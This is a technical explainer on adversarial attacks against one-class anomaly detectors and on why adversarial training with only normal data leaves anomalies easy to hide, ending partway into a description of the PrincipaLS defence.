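# Adversarial training for anomaly detectors that have no anomalies to learn from

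## How one-class detectors work and how they are attacked

Anomaly detection is the task of picking out observations that do not belong with the rest: a card payment that the card's owner did not make, a login from an unfamiliar machine, a cracked bottle on a production line. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality, and then put the definition in terms of probability. Normal data come from a distribution with density $p^+(x)$, and an anomaly is a point $x$ where $p^+(x) \le \tau$ for some small threshold $\tau$. ("Normal" means ordinary or acceptable here. It does not refer to the Gaussian bell curve.)

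The distribution $p^+$ is unknown for data such as photographs of bottles, so a detector has to estimate from examples where the normal data lie. It usually gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher for inputs that look less like the normal data. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores above it. If 95% of normal inputs score below the threshold, the other 5% cause false alarms. Raising the threshold produces fewer alarms but more missed anomalies. By the reasoning of Ruff and colleagues, a low threshold suits fraud detection or medical diagnosis, where missing an anomaly can have serious consequences, and a high one suits monitoring tasks with a constant stream of data.

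### Why the training data lack anomalies

A classifier that tells cats from dogs learns from labelled pictures of both, but an anomaly detector rarely has labelled anomalies to learn from. Anomalies are uncommon, and producing some of them would cause serious damage, so a factory will not normally wreck its machines to record the failure. Labelling also takes a pathologist's or an engineer's time.

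An anomaly is anything outside the normal data, so collecting more examples of anomalies would not really make them a single class. A classifier trained on a hundred photographs of scratched bottles learns to recognize scratches, but the next fault may be a missing cap. The standard approach is therefore to model only the normal data and treat departures from the model as anomalous, although Ruff and colleagues add that a few known anomalies, when available, can improve detection significantly.

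### Normal data only, unlabelled data, labelled classes

In the strictest setting, called the one-class setting, a detector is trained only on normal data and is known as a one-class detector. MVTec AD, a standard benchmark for industrial inspection, uses this setting. *SwinAD* (2026) describes the dataset as covering 15 categories of objects and textures, from bottles to carpet, with only normal images for training and a test set that mixes normal images with scratched, broken or contaminated ones.

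Researchers also make one-class problems out of ordinary classification datasets. They take MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, train on one digit, such as 8, and count every other digit as an anomaly at test time. They repeat this for each digit and average the results. This is a different kind of test from MVTec AD. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate sensory anomalies, such as a defect on the surface of a familiar object, from semantic anomalies, where the object belongs to another category.

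Training data are often collected from a machine or network without labels, so they may include a few anomalies. Ruff and colleagues write the source of such data as a mixture, $(1-\eta)P^+ + \eta P^-$, where $P^+$ generates normal data, $P^-$ generates anomalies and $\eta$ is the contamination rate. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) treats the one-class setting as the special case in which all the unlabelled data are normal, so $\eta = 0$. This assumption is made partly for convenience, since training sets that someone has confidently checked to be entirely normal are rare.

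Unlike one-class detection, out-of-distribution detection starts with normal data that carry class labels (airplane, frog, truck), and the model has to classify familiar inputs correctly as well as reject unfamiliar ones. In a typical test, the model is trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten labelled classes, and then has to reject images from another dataset, such as the house numbers of SVHN. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* that these methods do not carry over to the one-class setting, because they depend on labelled normal data to learn their features.

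### Reconstruction, distance and classification

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Training on normal data makes the rebuilding accurate for normal inputs, and the hope is that other inputs come out badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

$$A(x) = \|x - \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x))\|^2$$

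Ideally, an autoencoder trained only on 8s will redraw a 3 as something like an 8, and the difference between the input and the output shows that the 3 is an anomaly. But it can also reconstruct some anomalies well, and these score as normal even without an attacker.

Other detectors store the normal data, or a compact selection of them, and measure distance. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, work with a recent version. A large pretrained vision network, whose weights stay fixed, divides each normal image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, its feature vector. All these vectors go into a memory bank $\mathcal{M}$. A test image passes through the same network, and for each of its patches $p$ the detector looks up the closest stored vector:

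$$d(p) = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big(1 - \cos(p, m)\big)$$

The image's score is the mean of the largest 1% of these distances. For an image with 1,024 patches, that is the mean of about ten distances, so a small crack is enough to raise the score of the whole image.

A detector can also be a binary classifier that outputs the probability that an input is anomalous. Training such a classifier requires examples labeled as anomalies, which the one-class setting doesn't provide. Outlier exposure labels auxiliary data, such as stock photographs from the internet, as anomalies. If the normal data have class labels, an ordinary classifier can also serve as a detector. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses the probability that the classifier assigns to its top class and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

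### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Neural networks produce all of these scores, and they are known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these as inputs with small but deliberately worst-case changes that lead a network to a wrong answer with high confidence. An attacker who can compute the network's gradient can tell whether brightening or darkening each pixel will increase the model's error. The paper's fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error, in a single step.

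Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures the error of a model with weights $\theta$ on an input whose correct label is $y$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a pixel has changed by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest allowed value. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a pixel of brightness 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 stays between 112 and 128, however many steps the attacker takes.

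Adversarial training turns the attack into training material. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. The defender looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small, which is the outer minimization. In practice, for each batch of examples, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions.

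If the inner search, PGD, misses the worst change, the model trains against weaker attacks than it may face. Mądry and colleagues tested the search by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attacker using only gradients would do much better. Their best networks were still more than 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tested.

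### The attack on a detector

A one-class detector has no class label to get wrong, so the attacker aims at the score $A(x)$ instead. Mirzaei and colleagues give the step as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + y \cdot \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x A(x_t))$$

with $y = +1$ if the input is normal and $y = -1$ if it is an anomaly. The total change has to stay within $\epsilon$, as before, and Khan and Krawczyk write the projection into the formula.

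The sign of $y$ determines the kind of attack. For a normal input, the step goes up the gradient and raises the score until the detector flags something harmless, which is a false-alarm attack. For an anomaly, the minus sign reverses the step and lowers the score until the anomaly passes as normal, which is a hiding attack. For example, if brightening a certain pixel raises the score, the attacker brightens that pixel in a photograph of an intact bottle and darkens it in a photograph of a cracked one.

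An attacker needs a hiding attack to get a malicious program or a faulty part past a detector. An attacker might instead cause false alarms to stop a production line, or to wear out the staff until they ignore the warnings.

The scoring method affects how hard each attack is. With the memory bank described above, ten large distances out of 1,024 can be enough to flag an image. To hide a crack, an attacker therefore has to lower the distances for nearly all the patches it covers, while causing a false alarm requires raising only about ten. A memory bank also gives attackers a poor gradient, because the nearest stored vector can change from one step to the next. Khan and Krawczyk avoided this problem by training a small network to predict the distances and attacking that network instead. Its predictions were fairly accurate, with a rank correlation above 0.85 between predicted and true distances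 in every category.

These attacks are "white-box", meaning the attacker knows the detector's weights and scoring rule. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, attacked both normal inputs and anomalies in the same test. They point out that earlier work had altered only one or the other, which makes the attack much weaker.

### AUROC, and how it can fall below 50%

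The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) estimates it as the share of test pairs that the score orders correctly, counting ties as one half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

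For example, three normal inputs could have scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three anomalies could have scores of 3, 5 and 6. They form nine pairs of one normal input and one anomaly, and only one pair is in the wrong order, with the anomaly at 3 and the normal input at 4. Suppose an attacker can then shift any score by 2 points.

| Attack | Normal inputs | Anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 8/9 = 89% |
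| False alarms only | 3, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 6 | 5/9 = 56% |
| Hiding only | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 5/9 = 56% |
| Both | 3, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 4 | 2/9 = 22% |

Either attack alone brings the detector's AUROC close to 50%, the level of random guessing. Together they take it far below, because most pairs of a normal and an anomalous input are then ranked in the wrong order. Altering the input can't make random guessing worse, but an attacker can use the detector's own gradient to push each input's score in the wrong direction. Khan and Krawczyk measured this on MVTec AD, where the AUROC of a detector with four normal reference images per category fell from 97.5% to 25.8%. Inverting the score would not fix the detector, because it would then fail on unaltered inputs, and an attacker who knew about the inversion would change the sign of the gradient step.

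AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. With a threshold of 4.5, the detector in the table catches two of the three anomalies before the attack and raises no false alarms. After the two-sided attack, it flags only one input, which is normal. The two-sided AUROC of 22% also combines two threats. An operator who worries only about disguised anomalies would want the AUROC under hiding attacks alone, which is 56%.

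Yang and colleagues count normal inputs, rather than anomalies, as the positive class and use a confidence that is high for normal inputs. Reversing both the classes and the score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

### "Adversarially learned" and "robust"

A detector can be "adversarially learned" without adversarial training in the sense above. Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues (2018) built such a detector, ALOCC, in *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*. It follows the design of a generative adversarial network, in which two networks compete. One network receives a normal image with random noise added and reconstructs it. The other, the discriminator, tries to tell the reconstructions from the originals. At test time the discriminator's output is the score, with high values for normal inputs.

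ALOCC's training never searches for the most damaging change to an input, so the word "adversarially" in its full name does not imply protection against one. Its objective has a minimum and a maximum, much like that of Mądry and colleagues, which adds to the confusion. In ALOCC, however, the discriminator does the maximising, and the noise is random. When Lo and colleagues ran PGD against their version of ALOCC on MNIST, its AUROC dropped from 96.1% to 14.1%.

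"Robust" can mean that a detector tolerates contaminated training data. If a memory bank includes a few cracked bottles as normal, later cracks of the same kind will closely match them and score low. SoftPatch, a memory-bank detector, uses outlier scores for individual patches to limit this effect, and *ProCon* (2026) credits it with better robustness under noisy normal training data. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists several other methods for this problem, including FUN-AD, which rebuilds its memory bank repeatedly. A detector that tolerates contaminated training data may still have no defence against someone who alters the test image.

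## Why adversarial training needs examples from both sides

Adversarial training can run on normal data alone. For example, the training program alters a photograph of an intact bottle to raise its anomaly score, then adjusts the detector's weights so that the altered photograph scores low.

The difficulty is the label $y$ in the attack, whose sign decides between a false-alarm attack (+1) and a hiding attack (−1). Lo and colleagues use one formula both for attacking detectors and for training them, and they point out that in training, where they have only normal data, "the label y is always 1". The program therefore rehearses false-alarm attacks for as long as it runs, and it never rehearses a hiding attack. Written out, the objective is

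$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^+} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} A_\theta(x + \delta) \Big]$$

and no anomaly appears anywhere in it. A detector that gives every possible input a score of 0 solves this problem perfectly. In the case of an autoencoder, that would be a network that copies its input exactly, so that an intact bottle, a cracked bottle and a picture of a horse all come back with no reconstruction error. It calls everything normal, no attacker can make it raise a false alarm, and its adversarial loss is zero.

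Ordinary one-class training also allows the useless solution of giving every input a low anomaly score. *Noise & pattern* (2025) argues that a plain autoencoder's reconstruction objective rewards visual fidelity whether or not the input is normal, and that a narrower bottleneck doesn't change this objective. Designers rely on the network's limited capacity, which isn't part of the loss, to make it reconstruct anomalies badly. Adversarial training pushes the detector towards the useless solution because it requires a low score at every point within $\epsilon$ of every normal example. This region is larger than the one ordinary training covers, and may include anomalies just outside the normal data.

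In practice the detector does not collapse. Lo and colleagues trained an autoencoder on MNIST digits with PGD, and its clean AUROC fell only from 96.4% to 96.1%. Its AUROC under the two-sided attack rose from 5.1% to 35.7%, which is still worse than guessing. On MVTec AD, it rose from 3.2% to 5.3%. These figures fit the argument but can't prove it, because a two-sided AUROC doesn't separate hidden anomalies from false alarms. *PatchGuard* (2025) reports that other detectors trained without anomalies also remained vulnerable after adversarial training. It gives the same explanation, as do Mirzaei and colleagues.

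### A threshold on a line

For example, suppose each input is a single number $x$. Normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalies follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. The detector flags any $x$ with $|x| > 2$, and an attacker can shift any input by up to 0.6.

| Threshold | False alarms, no attack | False alarms, attacked | Missed anomalies, no attack | Missed anomalies, attacked |
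|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.6% | 16.2% | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| 2.6 | 0.9% | 4.6% | 8.1% | 21.2% |

With the threshold at 2, the attacker can cause a false alarm from the 16.2% of normal inputs that lie beyond 1.4. Someone who sees only normal data will respond by raising the threshold by the size of the attacker's budget, to 2.6. This returns the false-alarm rate under attack to its pre-attack level of 4.6%, so the defence looks like a complete success on the available data. But the attacker can now hide any anomaly up to 3.2, so the detector misses 21.2% of attacked anomalies, up from 8.1% with the threshold at 2.

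Training would continue past 2.6 too, because each increase in the threshold lowers the loss on normal data a little more. At a threshold of 10, the detector raises almost no false alarms but also misses almost every anomaly.

With samples from both sides, an engineer could choose a threshold that balances false alarms against missed anomalies. A threshold of about 2.25 minimizes the sum of the two error rates under attack, with 9.9% false alarms and 12.5% missed anomalies. If the anomalies had a mean of 8 instead of 4, the engineer could raise the threshold to 2.6 and the detector would still miss fewer than one attacked anomaly in a million. The normal data are identical in the two cases, so the engineer cannot tell which case applies from normal examples alone, however many there are.

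A neural network can reshape its score as well as shift a threshold. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) showed how this works in two dimensions. They trained a small network to separate normal points from outliers and varied which of them were attacked during training. Attacking only the normal points moved the boundary outwards and left a wide margin around them, though the margin was narrower on the side with outliers. So outliers restrain the boundary somewhat even when they are not attacked. Attacking only the outliers tightened the boundary around the normal points on the side with outliers, which slightly improved robustness for outliers and could reduce it for normal points. Attacking both combined these effects, and the margin grew mainly in directions without outliers.

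Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that access to outliers "sounds necessary" for adversarial training, even though ordinary detection can work without them. They also conclude that robustness on the two sides can conflict, so outliers allow training to account for the trade-off in the table but do not remove it.

Adversarial training needs examples of anomalies even when the normal data has class labels. A CIFAR-10 classifier with adversarial training is trained to tell an attacked image of an airplane from a truck, but not to reject an attacked image of a house number. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe such a model as robust only on the classes it was trained on.

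### Adversarial training without labels

Some versions of adversarial training need few labels or none, but they still need the data that the labels would describe. They therefore don't meet the needs of a one-class detector, which has no anomalies to train on, labeled or unlabeled.

The earliest of the methods considered here is virtual adversarial training, by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. In place of the correct label that an ordinary attack needs, Miyato and colleagues use the classifier's own current output:

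$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} D\big[\,p(y \mid x, \hat\theta),\; p(y \mid x + r, \hat\theta)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\hat\theta$ is the current weights. If the classifier gives a picture a 70% chance of being a cat and 30% of being a dog, the program searches for the small change to the picture that alters those two numbers most, then trains the classifier so that this change alters them less. The current output serves as a "virtual" label. Random noise would work poorly in place of this search, because a classifier that tolerates noise in most directions can still be very sensitive in one.

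Virtual adversarial training was meant to improve accuracy when labels are scarce, but it still uses labels. Its objective adds the smoothness penalty to an ordinary loss on labelled examples. Miyato and colleagues justify using the classifier's own outputs as virtual labels by saying that these will be close to the true labels when there are many labelled examples. A classifier whose only class is "normal" outputs 100% normal for every input. No perturbation changes that output, so the penalty is zero from the start.

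*Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) explains the method's success by the cluster assumption, which holds that the best boundary between classes runs through regions with little data. In a classifier trained on cats and dogs, smoothness pushes the boundary away from both groups until it settles in the gap between them. If the training data contains only cats, smoothness still pushes the boundary away from them, but there are no examples on the other side to limit how far it moves.

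Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, aimed at robustness directly. They split the adversarial loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}} + \mathbb{E}_x \sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'), f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The set $N_\epsilon(x)$ contains every image within the attack budget of $x$. A classifier can get an attacked image wrong because it was already wrong about the original (the first term) or because the attack changed its prediction (the second term). The second term compares the classifier's predictions on the original and attacked images, so unlabelled images are enough to reduce it. It also accounts for most of the errors under attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87% of unaltered images correctly, but only 46% of attacked ones.

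Uesato and colleagues tried two ways of using unlabelled images in adversarial training. One directly penalises changes in the prediction, much as virtual adversarial training does, but uses a multi-step PGD search. The other trains an ordinary classifier on the few labelled images, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled ones, and then runs standard adversarial training with those predicted labels. They used 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and treated much of the rest of the training set as unlabelled. Accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack reached 54.1%, compared with 32.5% for a model trained on the labelled images alone and 55.5% for one trained with the true labels of all the images. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels, the corresponding figures were 84.4%, 66.0% and 86.2%.

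So unlabelled data can replace nearly all of the labels for a classifier, but this does not carry over to a detector with only normal data. A constant prediction makes the second term zero. For a classifier, the first term, which is the loss on labelled examples from several classes, rules out constant predictions. If all the examples are normal, the constant prediction "normal" makes the first term zero as well.

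Their theorem shows the dependence even more clearly. It concerns two clouds of Gaussian data, centred at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ in $d$ dimensions. Under its conditions, one labelled example is enough for a robust error of at most 1%, provided the number of unlabelled examples is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. The unlabelled points already come from both clouds, so the label only has to indicate which cloud is which. A one-class detector's training points all come from one cloud, even if there are millions of them.

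Contrastive learning uses no labels in its main training stage. A network receives two randomly cropped or recoloured versions of one photograph and learns to give them similar features, while keeping them apart from the features of other photographs. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) search for a small change that makes the network mistake the photograph for a different one, then train the network to give the changed version features similar to the original's. The resulting classifiers were about as robust as those from strong supervised methods. But the network has only learned to tell individual photographs apart, so Kim and colleagues still need labels to fit a final layer that sorts the features into classes.

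The attack also trains the detector against a mistake that hardly matters for anomaly detection. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments* (2022) describes the attack as untargeted, because it ignores which photographs belong to the same class, and uses clusters found in the data to guide it. If every training photograph shows an intact bottle, the unguided attack makes one intact bottle look like another, and the clusters are only groups of intact bottles. Mirzaei and colleagues found that the standard contrastive loss falls short even after they add artificial anomalies. The loss still pushes normal images away from each other, which draws the attack away from the boundary between normal and anomalous images.

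This would be different if the unlabelled data included some anomalies, as contaminated training sets do. But a program would first have to guess which examples are anomalous, and *FrameShield* (2025) argues that, for video, adversarial training amplifies errors in such guesses.

### An assumption about anomalies

The missing class is a problem for anomaly detection in general, and researchers worked out the theory of it before adversarial examples in neural networks became a research topic. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) start by observing that a learner with only unlabelled data has to assume something about anomalies in advance. They assume that anomalies are not concentrated.

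Data can only be "concentrated" relative to something else, so Steinwart and colleagues introduce a known reference distribution $\mu$ alongside the unknown distribution $Q$ that produces the data. The density $h(x)$ measures how much more common $x$ is under $Q$ than under $\mu$, and $x$ is an anomaly if $h(x) \le \rho$, where the user chooses the level $\rho$.

This definition turns anomaly detection into ordinary two-class classification. Label the real data +1, draw artificial points from $\mu$ and label them −1, and mix the two so that a share $s = 1/(1+\rho)$ of the points is real. The probability that a point at $x$ is real is then

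$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s}$$

The probability that a point $x$ is real exceeds one half exactly when $h(x) > (1-s)/s = \rho$, so the best possible classifier for real against artificial points is also the best detector for anomalies as defined by $\mu$ and $\rho$. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that a sequence of classifiers approaches the smallest possible classification error if and only if the regions it accepts approach the correct one. Engineers had been adding artificial anomalies for years because it seemed to work, and these results justified the practice.

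This justification depends on the choice of $\mu$, which is part of the definition of an anomaly. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, with 90% of the real data spread evenly over the left half and the other 10% over the right half, and let $\rho = 1$. If $\mu$ is uniform, $h$ is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 on the left and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 on the right, so the right half is anomalous. If $\mu$ instead puts 95% of its points on the left, $h$ is 0.9/0.95 = 0.95 on the left and 0.1/0.05 = 2 on the right, so the left half is anomalous even though the real data haven't changed.

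Methods defined without an explicit reference distribution $\mu$ usually still assume one. Steinwart and colleagues list Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates among the popular algorithms that implicitly assume $\mu$ is uniform.

Steinwart and colleagues tested their approach on 16 months of network traffic from one working computer, summarised hour by hour in twelve numbers such as the count of sessions and the average bytes per session. They used uniform random points as the artificial class. A support vector machine that separated traffic from these points did much better than the standard one-class version at nearly all settings, and about as well as a mixture of Gaussians. But they scored each method on how well it separated real traffic from random points, and they concede that this may have disadvantaged the one-class version, which doesn't use a reference distribution.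 They also warn that a detector can score very well on this measure and still be very poor at finding intrusions, if intrusions don't resemble the random points.

### Detection as a game

*On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) replaces the fixed reference with an adversary. The learner knows the distribution $P$ of normal events and chooses the probability of rejecting each event, keeping the false alarm rate at or below $\delta$. The adversary knows all this and picks a distribution $Q$ of attacks to get as many as possible past the learner.

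If the adversary can pick any $Q$, a learner that follows fixed rules catches no attacks, because it has to accept some events and the adversary sends only those. A learner that randomises can do slightly better by rejecting each event with probability $\delta$, whatever the event looks like. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, this catches 5% of attacks. These results hold even if the learner knows the normal distribution perfectly, so more normal data cannot help.

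To get a game worth playing, El-Yaniv and Nisenson require attacks to differ from normal behaviour by some minimum amount:

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\ge\; \Lambda$$

The constraint uses $D(Q \,\|\, P)$ because this order forces attacks to include enough of the events that normal users rarely produce. $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ would not restrict the adversary, who could make it arbitrarily large by almost never using some event that normal users do produce. If the learner can gain anything at all, the adversary's best plan uses at most two events. When it uses two, one is rare enough to satisfy the constraint and the other is common enough to get past the detector.

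Even the usual rule of rejecting the rarest events is best only against some adversaries. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give an example with three events that normal users produce with probabilities 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85. The false-alarm limit is 0.1, so the learner can reject the first event or the second but not both. If attacks produce the three events with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, rejecting the second event catches twice as many attacks as rejecting the first, although the first is rarer among normal users. For a learner with fixed rules, rejecting the rarest events is the best worst-case policy only if the adversary has a wide enough choice of attacks.

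In that case, El-Yaniv and Nisenson also create an artificial second class. Filling the whole input space uniformly would take far too many points, so their algorithm lays a grid over the space, scatters artificial points only in cells that contain real data, and rejects everything outside those cells. A classifier then separates real from artificial points, and a threshold on its output sets the false-alarm rate. With enough data, the method converges to rejecting the regions of lowest density.

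Their adversary differs somewhat from the one in adversarial training, which starts from a particular anomaly and can change it only slightly. But the perturbation budget plays a similar role to $\Lambda$. Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 generally can't turn an image of a cracked bottle into one of an intact bottle. If the budget were large enough to turn any anomaly into a normal input, the hopeless version of the game would apply, and no training method would help.

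### What artificial outliers have to supply

Adversarial training for a detector therefore needs a second term:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^+} \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, +1)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu} \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, z+\delta, -1)\Big]$$

The outliers $z$ come from a source $\mu$ that somebody has to choose, and $\lambda$ sets their weight. A detector that calls everything normal now has a large loss, and training now includes hiding attacks. However, these attacks start from outliers drawn from $\mu$, while a real attacker will use real anomalies. The artificial outliers are therefore themselves an assumption about anomalies, given as examples.

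In the threshold example, suppose that the real anomalies still have a mean of 4, but the engineer trains with artificial outliers whose mean is 8. The threshold that minimizes the sum of the error rates under attack is now about 4.1. The detector appears to perform very well there, with about 0.05% false alarms and 0.05% missed outliers under attack. But an attacker could get about 76% of real anomalies past it, compared with 8.1% for the original threshold of 2, which involved no adversarial training.

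Outliers can also be too close to normal images. If an outlier and a normal image differ by no more than $2\epsilon$ in every pixel, an attacker can turn both into the same image halfway between them, and any label the detector gives that image will be wrong for one of the two. With an attack budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$, the two must differ by more than 16 brightness levels in at least one pixel. Most visible defects easily exceed this threshold, but that doesn't guarantee that a detector can learn to tell the two apart.

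*Noise & pattern* argues that real anomalies are not strictly required, and that artificial corruption is enough when it captures the essential aspects of real structural defects. That condition is much the same as the one on $\mu$, and checking it takes some knowledge of real defects. *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation* (2025) adds that without prior knowledge of both normal and abnormal data, there is no guarantee that a distorted normal image is an anomaly. For example, someone might rotate a photograph of an intact screw by 90 degrees and label it an anomaly. If screws on the real production line can lie at any angle, the second term of the objective trains the detector to flag a good screw, and to keep flagging it under attack.

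## An autoencoder adversarially trained on normal images only

In theory, adversarial training on normal data alone should make it harder for an attacker to cause false alarms but not to hide anomalies. Lo and colleagues ran an early systematic test of such training in 2021. They attacked seven autoencoder-based detectors: a plain autoencoder, ALOCC and five more elaborate variants.

The researchers used five datasets. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, they took one class at a time as the normal data. The other two were MVTec AD and ShanghaiTech, a collection of video from 13 scenes. They resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels. This barely changes MNIST images, and CIFAR-10 images are already that size, but MVTec AD photographs lose most of their detail, and a fine scratch may disappear.

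Lo and colleagues used eight attacks. Five were white-box, including the fast gradient sign method, PGD and an attack that changes only a one-pixel frame around the image. For the sixth, they computed the changes on a different detector, as an attacker without access to the target would have to. The last two targeted their own defence. PGD took five steps, with a budget of 25/255 on MNIST, 16/255 on Fashion-MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ShanghaiTech, and 2/255 on MVTec AD.

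The table gives the plain autoencoder's AUROC when PGD attacks normal inputs and anomalies alike.

| Dataset | No attack | PGD, no defence | PGD, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.4% | 5.1% | 35.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.2% | 8.8% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.0% | 3.4% | 14.5% |
| MVTec AD | 66.7% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| ShanghaiTech | 52.3% | 3.4% | 16.8% |

Adversarial training helps on every dataset, but under attack the detector still does worse than guessing on all five. On CIFAR-10 and ShanghaiTech, it was barely better than guessing before the attack, so it had little performance to lose. On MVTec AD, changing each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 lowered the AUROC to 3.2%.

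Lo and colleagues also tried three defences from image classification that build on adversarial training. On MNIST these scored between 29.5% and 36.6%, about the same as adversarial training alone or slightly worse.

### One side at a time

Lo and colleagues then repeated the PGD test on three datasets with only one side under attack, which separates false alarms from hidden anomalies.

| Dataset | False alarms only, no defence | False alarms only, after training | Hiding only, no defence | Hiding only, after training |
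|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16.7% | 74.5% | 93.9% | 75.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28.4% | 65.6% | 78.8% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.1% | 30.9% | 33.2% | 32.8% |

On MNIST, hiding attacks lowered the undefended autoencoder's AUROC only from 96.4% to 93.9%. After adversarial training, the attacks brought it down to 75.3%. The training made false alarms much harder to cause but anomalies easier to hide, much as raising the threshold does in the one-dimensional example. Lo and colleagues explain that the defences overfit to attacked normal images because they train on nothing else. The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 hiding attacks were about equally effective before and after adversarial training.

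The undefended autoencoder was far more vulnerable to attacks that caused false alarms than to attacks that disguised anomalies as normal. One likely reason is that reconstruction error can't fall below zero but can rise a lot. On MNIST, an operator worried only about disguised anomalies would have been better off without adversarial training.

### PrincipaLS

Lo and colleagues' remedy, PrincipaLS (Principal Latent Space), restricts the code that the encoder passes to the decoder. A one-class detector needs less information than an image classifier, which has to tell many classes apart. The detector only needs enough to reconstruct normal images and, as Lo and colleagues point out, should reconstruct everything else badly.

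The plain autoencoder's code is far from restricted, since it holds eight times as many numbers as a greyscale input image. The encoder halves the image's width and height three times, which reduces 32 by 32 pixels to a grid of 4 by 4 positions. The number of channels starts at 64 and doubles with each layer, reaching 512 in the fourth. With one number per channel at each position, the code has 8,192 numbers, compared with 1,024 pixels in the image.

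PrincipaLS shrinks the code with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. It keeps only those directions, applying PCA first across channels and then across positions.

At each position $i$, the code is a list of 512 numbers, $Z_i$. PrincipaLS subtracts a stored mean $\mu_V$ and measures how far the remainder extends along a single stored direction $u_V$:

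$$z_i = (Z_i - \mu_V)\cdot u_V$$

This leaves one number per position, or a 4-by-4 map $z$. The second step compares the map with eight stored maps, the columns of $U_S$, after subtracting a mean map $\mu_S$:

$$s = (z - \mu_S)\,U_S$$

The whole image is now eight numbers. PrincipaLS then reverses both steps to rebuild a code of the original size:

$$\hat z = s\,U_S^\top + \mu_S, \qquad \hat Z_i = \hat z_i\,u_V + \mu_V$$

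The decoder draws its reconstruction from $\hat Z$, and the anomaly score is the reconstruction error as before.

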